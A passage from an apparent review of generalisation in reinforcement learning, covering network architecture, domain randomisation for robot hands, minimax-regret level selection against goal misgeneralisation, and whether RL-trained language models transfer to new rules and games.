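A larger network also helped in CoinRun. IMPALA-CNN did better on new levels with five blocks of layers instead of three and each layer twice as wide, but enlarging it further brought diminishing returns.

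How the layers connect may matter more than how many there are. IMPALA-CNN's convolutional layers turn a Procgen screen into 32 feature maps, each an eight-by-eight grid showing where some pattern occurs. All 2,048 numbers then feed into a layer of 256 units, which holds 84% of the network's weights. Because this layer has separate weights for each position, the network can respond differently to the same enemy in different parts of the screen.

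Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, noticed the problem after a programming mistake removed most of this layer's weights and the agent still played well. Their network replaces each map F with its average:

$$g_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} F_{ijc}$$

H and W are the map's height and width, and c is its index. The next layer receives 32 numbers instead of 2,048. Across all 16 Procgen games, the largest network of this kind scored 17% higher on new levels than the largest IMPALA-CNN, with 35% fewer weights. At a smaller size, the two designs differed modestly on 200 easy training levels and more on new ones, so part of the gain was better generalisation.

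Pooling probably helps because averaging discards most of the information about position. When Trumpp and colleagues shifted the characters in bigfish by a few pixels, IMPALA-CNN's action probabilities changed a great deal, while the new network's changed much less. The gains were largest in games where the camera does not follow the player. In coinrun and ninja, the camera follows the player, so an object's position on the screen shows how far it is from the player. IMPALA-CNN therefore did better at first on easy levels. On hard levels this advantage faded with longer training. Like the relative coordinates used for object-based agents, pooling builds in an assumption about which differences matter, but it does not require a list of objects.

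Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added the same pooling to Rainbow and raised its scores across 60 Atari games. The original network played worse when widened, but the pooled network improved as it grew. These agents played the games they had trained on, so the result shows that pooling helps learning outside Procgen, but not that it helps transfer there. Two other remedies, pruning and resetting inactive units, had helped value-learning agents on Atari, but neither improved PPO on Procgen when Trumpp and colleagues tried them.

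### A thousand layers

When the input is a list of joint angles and positions instead of a picture, RL networks usually have two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, used up to 1,024 on simulated robots. Their agents learn by contrastive RL, which needs no designed reward. The agent receives a goal g, and a network gives a score f(s, a, g) for how well action a in state s leads there. Training teaches it to pick out a state that really did come later in the same episode, g_i, from states g_j taken from other episodes, by minimising

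$$-\log\frac{e^{f(s_i,a_i,g_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(s_i,a_i,g_j)}}$$

This is classification, and the labels come from what happened, so the targets contain no bootstrapped predictions. Going from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied the time spent near the goal by 2 to 5 in robot-arm tasks, by over 20 in long mazes and by over 50 in humanoid tasks. The TD methods in the comparison gained nothing from more than 4 layers. That agrees with the evidence that bootstrapping damages a network's features, although the methods differ in other ways too.

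Most of these scores measure learning, but one experiment tested transfer. A four-legged robot trained in a U-shaped maze with every goal at most 3 units from its start, and was then tested on goals further away. With a 4-layer network, it reached only the nearest test goal, 4 units away. With 64 layers, it sometimes reached the furthest, which required joining up stretches it had practised separately. The robot was tested in the same maze it trained in, so the experiment does not show that depth helps in a new one.

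The benefit of depth also depends on the data. Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience. The deep network did much better when a deep agent had gathered the experience, but both did badly when a shallow agent had. In preliminary tests on fixed sets of recorded experience, extra depth brought little or no gain.

### From a simulator to a real hand

Whatever its network design, an agent cannot learn about conditions if its training contains no information about them. Domain randomisation addresses this by varying the simulator's properties from episode to episode, so that the real world may look to the agent like another variation.

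*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used PPO to train a five-fingered robot hand, entirely in simulation, to turn a block to a requested orientation. After each success, the hand received a new target, until it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 successes. The researchers varied friction, masses, joint damping, block size and other properties between episodes. They also added noise to the observations and imitated effects that the simulator lacked, such as delays and slack in the motors. They then trained policies with groups of these variations removed, and tested one policy from each version ten times on the real hand.

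| Training simulator | Median successes in a row | Range over ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| All variations | 13 | 1 to 50 |
| No observation noise | 8.5 | 1 to 45 |
| No variation in physics | 2 | 1 to 7 |
| No imitation of missing effects | 2 | 0 to 16 |
| No variations | 0 | 0 to 6 |

The trials varied widely, but the difference between the first row and the last is too large to put down to luck. Learning the task took about 100 years of simulated experience with variations and about 3 without them, or 50 and 1.5 hours of computing. The same policy still did better in simulation, where it achieved a median of 50 rotations. After further training, the median on the real hand with an eight-sided prism was 5. With a sphere, the policy never achieved more than a few rotations on the real hand, possibly because the training had not varied the properties that affect rolling.

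More recent robotics work confirms that varying the training conditions helps, within limits. *ZEST* (2026), which transfers athletic movements to real robots, varies friction, masses and random pushes, but warns that too much variation makes a policy overly cautious or aggressive. *AffordSim* (2026) tested robots trained to put a banana on a plate, using simulated demonstrations rather than reinforcement learning. The best policy succeeded in 5 of 10 trials when training included all the variations, and in 1 of 10 when the objects' positions had not been varied.

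### Measuring instead of randomising

If the unknown properties are few and measurable, it may be better to measure them. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compared the two approaches on a pendulum, using a second simulator in place of a real pendulum. The pendulum in the second simulator had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, while the training simulator assumed 1.0 for both. Returns are negative costs, so a return nearer zero is better.

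An agent trained with the wrong mass and length for the target pendulum scored −771. Varying both between 0.3 and 3.0 during training, a range that includes the true values, gave −749, which is no clear improvement. Training on values estimated from ten short recordings of the target pendulum gave −344. Once any measurements were available, adding variation around the estimates made the agent worse. A single policy trained for the whole range was mediocre on every pendulum in it.

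Rizvi and Tomar limit this conclusion to cases like theirs, where only two numbers are unknown and the simulator can reproduce the target exactly. The robot-hand researchers also calibrated their simulator, but no setting of its parameters would have made it match the real hand, because it treated soft contacts as rigid and applied forces directly at the joints instead of through tendons. Measurement therefore deals with wrong parameter values, and randomisation with errors like these that no parameter values can remove.

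Theory offers little help in choosing the randomisation range. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known bounds on the loss from simulation to reality under domain randomisation all assume, at a minimum, that the set of actions is finite, but most robots have a continuous set of actions.

### Choosing levels by regret

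Ordinary randomisation draws environments from a fixed distribution, so important but rare cases have little influence on training. It can therefore leave goal misgeneralisation uncorrected. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese lies in the top left corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best return may never correct this behaviour.

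Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study an objective that gives such cases more weight. The regret of a policy on level c is its shortfall against the best policy for that level:

$$G(\pi; c) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi'; c) - J(\pi; c)$$

Minimax-regret training aims to find the policy whose largest regret over all levels is smallest. An adversary picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary picks levels where the cheese is away from the corner, which raises the mouse's regret from an average of 0.01 to nearly 1.

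Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if levels that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one make up no more than a fraction ε of training, some policy within ε of the best average return pursues the wrong goal at test time. They also prove that when the training objective is minimax regret, every policy within ε of the optimum is within ε of the best return on the intended goal, whatever mixture of levels the test contains.

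The second proof assumes that the agent observes everything about the level, so one policy could in principle play every level perfectly, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on any mixture of levels. When the agent cannot observe the whole level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the bound weakens by that amount.

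Under the theorem, the training algorithm still has to find the high-regret levels, which is the hard part. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods. Prioritised level replay draws levels from the generator, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps those with the highest regret for further practice. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the levels it keeps. Both normally estimate regret as the agent's highest return so far on a level minus its current average return on that level.

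In the maze game, agents trained on a fixed distribution learned to look for the cheese only if it was away from the corner in at least about 10% of levels. With either regret method, 1% was enough. ACCEL was reliable in all three games at every proportion tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000, but only when a program calculated each level's best possible return exactly.

With the ordinary estimate of regret, ACCEL did worse than the fixed distribution in a game of keys and chests. The levels that distinguish the goals in this game have few chests, so an agent rarely earns a high return by chance. The best return seen so far is therefore too low, which makes the estimated regret too small, and ACCEL fails to keep levels that it should. Prioritised replay also cannot select a level that the generator never produces, whereas ACCEL can create one if its edits can move the cheese.

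### Changing the reward

Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues changed the reward rather than the training environment (*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Their method, GERS, trains PPO on one simulated robot with standard physics and adds a weighted sum of the robot's state and action variables to the reward. An evolutionary search adjusts the weights over up to 100 rounds. In each round, it tries 60 sets of weights, trains a policy briefly with each, and scores the policies by their original reward in 25 validation environments with altered physics. The search uses only these scores, and the agent never trains in the validation environments.

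The tests used 100 further environments with two properties (mass and either friction or gravity) scaled to between 0.1 and 3 times their normal values. The comparison method, domain randomisation, trained directly on the validation environments. The table gives average returns over five runs.

| Robot | PPO, standard physics only | Domain randomisation | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
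| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

None of the differences between GERS and the other methods is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Five runs per method were too few for any difference to reach significance. Even if every GERS run beat every PPO run, the test would give a p-value of 0.0079, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.00625.

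A second difficulty is that each round keeps the policy with the best validation score out of 60. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that this selection alone might explain the gain, and suggest repeating the search with the reward unchanged. The search also takes up to 490 million training steps, compared with 50 million for domain randomisation. The validation environments came from the same range as the test environments, so the method requires much the same advance knowledge as domain randomisation. Performance dropped sharply when both properties went well beyond that range.

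### Telling the agent where it is

A policy trained on many variations of a task has to compromise between them if its input does not show which one it is in. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives an extreme example. The context c and the action a are each 0 or 1, and the agent earns 1 only if they differ. If both contexts are equally likely, a policy that does not receive c as an input averages 1/2, however much it trains, while a policy that does can always earn 1.

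Giving the agent the context, such as a robot's payload or the surface it walks on, can therefore improve zero-shot transfer. But Biedenkapp cautions that adding these numbers to the observation doesn't always work. Some algorithms benefit more than others, and adding the context can require very different training settings. Alternatively, a second network can take the context as input and produce some of the policy's weights. Both methods require someone to measure the context at test time and decide beforehand which properties matter.

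An agent with memory can sometimes work out the context. In Biedenkapp's example, one attempt is enough if the context stays fixed and the agent sees its reward. The robot hand's policy had a recurrent network that did something similar. After five seconds of simulated handling, the network's memory contained enough information to tell in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

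On the real robot hand, the policy with memory had a median of 13 successes in a row, compared with 3.5 for the policy without memory. Andrychowicz and colleagues collected these results at different times, and repairs to the hand may have affected them. But they found that memory made no difference in a simulator without variations, where there was nothing to infer. This supports the explanation that the agent was using its memory to adapt.

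Some information can help even if it is available only in training. The hand's value network received exact joint angles and speeds, which the real sensors could not supply reliably. The policy network did not receive them, and PPO needs the value network only during training, so the real hand could run without them.

### Training on millions of tasks

Memory and automatic task selection can also work together across a much wider range of tasks. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team trained an agent called AdA on a vast set of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. AdA used a large transformer as its memory, and the training program prioritised tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. On tasks held out from training, AdA experimented, remembered the results and improved about as quickly as people did, without changing its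 weights.

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent on tens of millions of generated two-dimensional physics tasks, from grasping and walking to simple video games. Without further training, the agent could solve some tasks designed by people. It also learned new tasks more easily than an agent trained from scratch, including some where training from scratch failed completely.

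These results extend the finding that more training levels help, but the test tasks still used the same parts and physics engine as the training tasks. A designer who follows this approach has to build a space of tasks wide enough to contain something like the test task, and pay for the training, but doesn't have to predict the particular task. Language pretraining can also give an agent broad experience, and it doesn't require a simulator.

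### What each remedy needs in advance

| Change | What a designer needs beforehand | Where it has helped |
|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty, dropout | Nothing specific to the test | New CoinRun levels; other modes of Atari games |
| Average pooling | A game where absolute position matters little | New Procgen levels; Atari, but only on the training games |
| Greater depth with contrastive RL | Goals to practise on | Longer routes in a familiar maze |
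| Domain randomisation | The properties that may differ, and rough ranges | Real robots |
| Measuring the target | Access to the target, and a simulator that can match it | A simulated pendulum |
| Regret-based selection | A generator or editor that can produce the crucial levels, with correct rewards | Three grid games |
| GERS | Scores from environments similar to the test | Four simulated robots, without statistical significance |
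| Memory | Training environments that vary | A real robot hand |

Domain randomisation has the strongest evidence of transfer outside its training setting, because it was tested on a real robot hand that was not generated from the simulator's list of variations. It requires more work from the designer than general-purpose changes to the network, such as a weight penalty, but the measured gains in transfer from those changes are mostly on new levels of the same games. Those changes also cannot teach an agent which of two goals its designer intended if both earn the same reward throughout training. Choosing levels by regret can, provided that the search space contains a level where the two goals earn different rewards.

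Combining changes to training seems to help most when each does something the others don't. In CoinRun, three forms of regularisation together barely improved on one. On the robot hand, training with varied physics made it useful for the agent to identify its surroundings, and memory allowed it to do so. Policies that lacked one or the other managed only a few rotations.

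## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning generalise better?

A language model first gains broad experience by learning to predict enormous amounts of text, and developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. Models trained this way tend to do well on new problems of the kind they were trained on, unlike agents trained from scratch on a few hundred Procgen levels. They perform less reliably when the rules change, and it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from reinforcement learning rather than from the earlier training on text.

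### What a pretrained start changes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In MDP terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. In the set-up studied in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a program checks the finished answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.

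For a network with random weights, this task would be like guessing the code to a combination lock, because ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10⁵⁰ sequences. A pretrained model puts most of its probability on sensible text, so it may solve a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, which is frequent enough for it to learn from.

A common algorithm for this training is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a relative of PPO without a value function. It samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards r:

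$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in answer i according to the advantage A_i. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts gets at least one correct answer in about 8% of groups of eight, while one that succeeds once in a million almost never does.

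Some explanations of poor transfer therefore apply much less to language models. GRPO doesn't bootstrap, so inaccurate early value estimates cannot distort the network's features, and the instability that theorists study in value learning cannot arise. The reward for a given answer also stays the same throughout training. PPO trains a value network, so language models trained with it may still have these problems in a milder form. Pretraining also gives language models the kind of general knowledge that helped people with HackAtari's modified games.

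Other explanations for poor generalisation still apply to language models. Several different rules can earn the same reward on a limited set of training problems, and the model learns only from answers it happens to produce.

### New rules and new surroundings

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. It tested both methods on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and pictures, using two tasks. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from the numbers on four cards. In the other task, it followed directions through city streets.

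The model first received some SFT, then either PPO or more SFT, with equal amounts of computation. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, and the model navigated with compass directions. In some tests, the face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, or the model had to use commands such as "left" and "slightly right", and the prompt stated the new rule. Other tests changed only the visual input. The scores below are percentages, and where the navigation commands changed, they give the share of individual steps that were correct.

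| Change in the test | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as pictures, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation in text, new commands | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation with pictures, new commands | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Other cities instead of New York | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

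Reinforcement learning improved every score, while SFT lowered every one. But the gains with new card values were small, and the model still failed about 85% of those hands. The drop to 1.3% after SFT may be due in large part to the training examples, since a model trained only on answers that use compass directions may keep giving them whatever the prompt asks for.

The advantage of reinforcement learning also depended on how much SFT came before it. Without any SFT, the model produced such rambling text that the checking program could not find an answer to reward, and every run failed. After too much SFT, the model kept applying the training rule, and reinforcement learning could not correct this.

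Practice at correcting mistakes helped too. The checker reported what was wrong with an answer, and the model could try again. Training raised success under the new card values by 5.99 percentage points when the model had ten attempts per hand, but by only 0.48 points when it had one. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' argument that agents transfer badly when they never learn what to do after a wrong guess.

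Results from one model on two tasks are not enough to establish a general difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the difference partly to data and proposes filtering the examples used for SFT. It also notes that in fairly small models, SFT on a stronger model's answers can produce better reasoning than reinforcement learning.

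### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems that it could not solve before. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 50% because the trained model never solves the second problem.

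Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their untrained versions overtook them as the number of attempts, k, increased. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters (weights) solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results.

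The untrained models' success does not seem to come from lucky guesses. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved, and usually found at least one valid solution per problem. The untrained model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though this was checked on only two problems. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k tested.

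The guessing game described earlier has the same trade-off between committing to one answer and varying the guesses. But lost variety explains only part of the result. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's answers as varied as the untrained model's, the trained model still solved fewer problems at large k.

Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. A model that needs 128 attempts is of little use unless something can pick out the correct answer, as software tests can for code, so making a rare success routine is a large practical gain. The results come from models of at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training, so they do not establish a limit on what longer training of larger models can achieve.

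*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that training can take a model beyond its starting abilities if it follows a curriculum. The GRPO formula suggests how this might work. A model learns almost nothing from a problem it solves once in a million attempts, but practice on easier problems might raise that rate to once in a hundred, and the harder problem would then provide useful feedback. Cobbe and colleagues proposed a similar implicit curriculum to explain their Procgen results.

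### The Oracle Performance Gap

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, checked how much it matters to keep a benchmark's training and test questions apart, by also training a model directly on the test questions. They call this model the oracle, and define the Oracle Performance Gap as

$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{oracle}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{oracle}}}$$

where both P's are the share of test questions answered correctly on the first attempt. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO. MATH contains competition problems, GSM8K school word problems, DeepScaler a mixture of harder mathematics problems, and HeadQA questions from Spanish medical exams.

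| Benchmark | No further training | RL on training questions | RL on test questions | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

The gaps were much larger for SFT, at 35% on MATH and 32% on HeadQA. But the models given SFT on the training questions scored far below the original model on all four benchmarks. SFT had evidently damaged them, so they make a poor comparison.

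HeadQA is the clearest success for reinforcement learning. Training raised the score by 23 points whether or not the model had seen the test questions, so what it learned carried over to new exam questions. Elsewhere, a small gap is less informative because the oracle itself had learned little. A method that teaches nothing always has a gap of zero, like the random player in the three-square game. On MATH, for example, a smaller model scored 62.2% before training and 64.6% after training on either set.

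The oracle is also a weak upper limit for GRPO, which can only reinforce answers that the model produces. If the model never answers a test question correctly, training on that question does not show it the solution. Much of the improvement may come from using existing knowledge more reliably. With a tenth of the MATH training questions, the larger model scored 73.6%, close to the 74.0% it scored with all of them.

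Leaked test questions could also make the gap small. Chen and colleagues argue against this because their trained models beat the original one, but a model can improve during clean training even if part of its score still comes from leaked questions. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit (2026) deliberately put benchmark questions into models' pretraining data, then trained the models further on clean data. Both SFT and GRPO brought back the benefit of the leak. After SFT, the leak inflated scores only on the leaked benchmarks, whereas after GRPO it also raised scores on related benchmarks that had not leaked.

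### Where the trained models failed

A small gap on one benchmark doesn't show how well a model handles questions unlike those in it. Chen and colleagues therefore trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five sets that were increasingly distant from them in meaning. The larger model gained 7.3, 6.5, 5.0 and 1.3 points on the first four sets and lost 2.5 on the most distant. The steady decline is good evidence that the training was narrow. The loss on the last set is less certain because each set had only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is only two problems.

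A second test grouped problems by difficulty. On the hardest of five levels, the smaller model scored 22.5% before training, 32.5% after training on the easiest problems and 47.5% after training on the hardest. The larger model scored 50.0%, 50.0% and 52.5% respectively, so it gained little from training on the hardest problems. The researchers used these test questions to choose which version of each model to keep, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

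The model failed most strikingly when a problem replaced a familiar rule with a false one. In one problem, it had to add and subtract before multiplying and dividing, and find the value of (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0. The answer under that rule is 3, but the model followed the normal order and answered 1. Accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on altered ones. Three reviewers judged about 94% of a sample of altered problems clear and solvable, so faulty questions can't explain most of the drop. But Chen and colleagues don't report the model's score before reinforcement learning, and its tendency to follow the normal rules may come entirely from pretraining.

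### Models trained to play games

Games allow a closer comparison with the agents in earlier sections. Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter language model on three puzzle games without telling it the rules. After every few episodes, the model revised its own written account of the rules and its strategy. It reached success rates of 54% in Minesweeper, 84% in Sokoban and 97% in Frozen Lake. Without training, the same model won 26% of Minesweeper games, even with the correct rules in its prompt. These results show that the model learned the games it practised, but they don't show transfer to other games.

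*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a test of transfer within one game. Gamer, a model that plays with a keyboard and mouse, was trained first on thousands of hours of recorded play, then by supervised learning on annotated play, and finally by reinforcement learning. On two quests kept out of training, its success rate rose from 34% and 48% after the first stage to 80% and 84% after the last. This gain cannot all be attributed to reinforcement learning, because the supervised stage came in between. The survey also covers a study of 120 pretraining configurations, in which more varied game worlds improved play in related worlds but brought only limited gains in distant ones.

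### Prompted models in unfamiliar games

Most tests of the strongest models involve no training on the game. The model receives a prompt and notes or records from earlier attempts, but its weights do not change. Its developer has probably used reinforcement learning on other tasks, so success shows what the whole system can do but not how much reinforcement learning contributed.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Players have five or ten episodes to work out the rules. In the table, 100 is the best score known or estimated to be possible. OpenCode and Claude Code are programs that let a model keep notes and run code.

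| Player | Best episode | Average episode |
|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Average person | 43.6 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 |

The best models did far better than the average participant. The human lead in the first row is also smaller than it looks, because the researchers picked the best of 21 to 30 people separately for each game, whereas a model's figure averages the best episodes of three trials. However, the participants could not use code. The comparison leaves out newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, so the lead may already be gone.

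In half the games, the characters or layout change between episodes while the rule stays the same. Li and colleagues tested seven models on these games and on versions that repeated exactly. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per episode when the game repeated and 2.2 when it changed, while Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.1 and 3.5. Weaker models sometimes remembered what had worked without figuring out why. GPT-5 Mini, choosing dishes for a king, kept serving the first item on the menu even though the menu changed, much like the mouse that ran to the corner instead of to the cheese.

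The program around the model can matter as much as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's best-episode score was 57.0 in OpenCode and 74.3 in Codex, its developer's own program. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, studied this in Slay the Spire 2, a card game with hundreds of decisions per run. In a public benchmark, five configurations of leading models had won no games at the lowest difficulty, where the game's developer reports that people win 16% of runs. With a program that rebuilt the prompt for each decision, a model won three games out of ten. It won six out of ten when it also received written strategy advice, though the difference between three and six could easily be chance. *AlphaDefect* (2026) distinguishes such general-purpose models from agents trained specifically for the game, whose scores measure specialised skill.

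How quickly a model makes decisions also limits how well it transfers. According to Luo and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 52.1 on four game benchmarks when the game waited for its decisions, but 17.6 when the game kept running. An 8-billion-parameter version of Gamer fell only from 33.9 to 29.5. The larger model made better decisions, but often made them too late to be useful.

Renaming the parts of a game tests whether a model follows the stated rules or relies on familiar words, much as recolouring a character tests an Atari agent. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) ran this test on 35 games, asking models to work out the states that a series of moves would produce. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B did significantly worse when random strings replaced the names, and worse still when unrelated dictionary words did. Gemini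 2.5 Pro showed no significant loss with random strings. All three are older models, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

Familiar names help a model only if the game's rules match what the names suggest. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a set of text games where a small weapon may be needed against a large creature, models did not reliably do better with ordinary names than with meaningless syllables.
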